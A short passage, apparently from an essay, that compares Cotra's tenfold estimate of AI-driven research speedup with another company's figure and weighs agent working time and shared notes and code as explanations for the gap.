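Cotra's tenfold estimate is for a different company a few months later, and an agent can do much more than a person in eight hours, which probably explains most of the difference. Shared notes and code could explain some of it. If sharing doubled what each researcher and their agents achieved, better and faster models would need to supply only a fivefold gain instead of tenfold. The published figures are consistent with either possibility.
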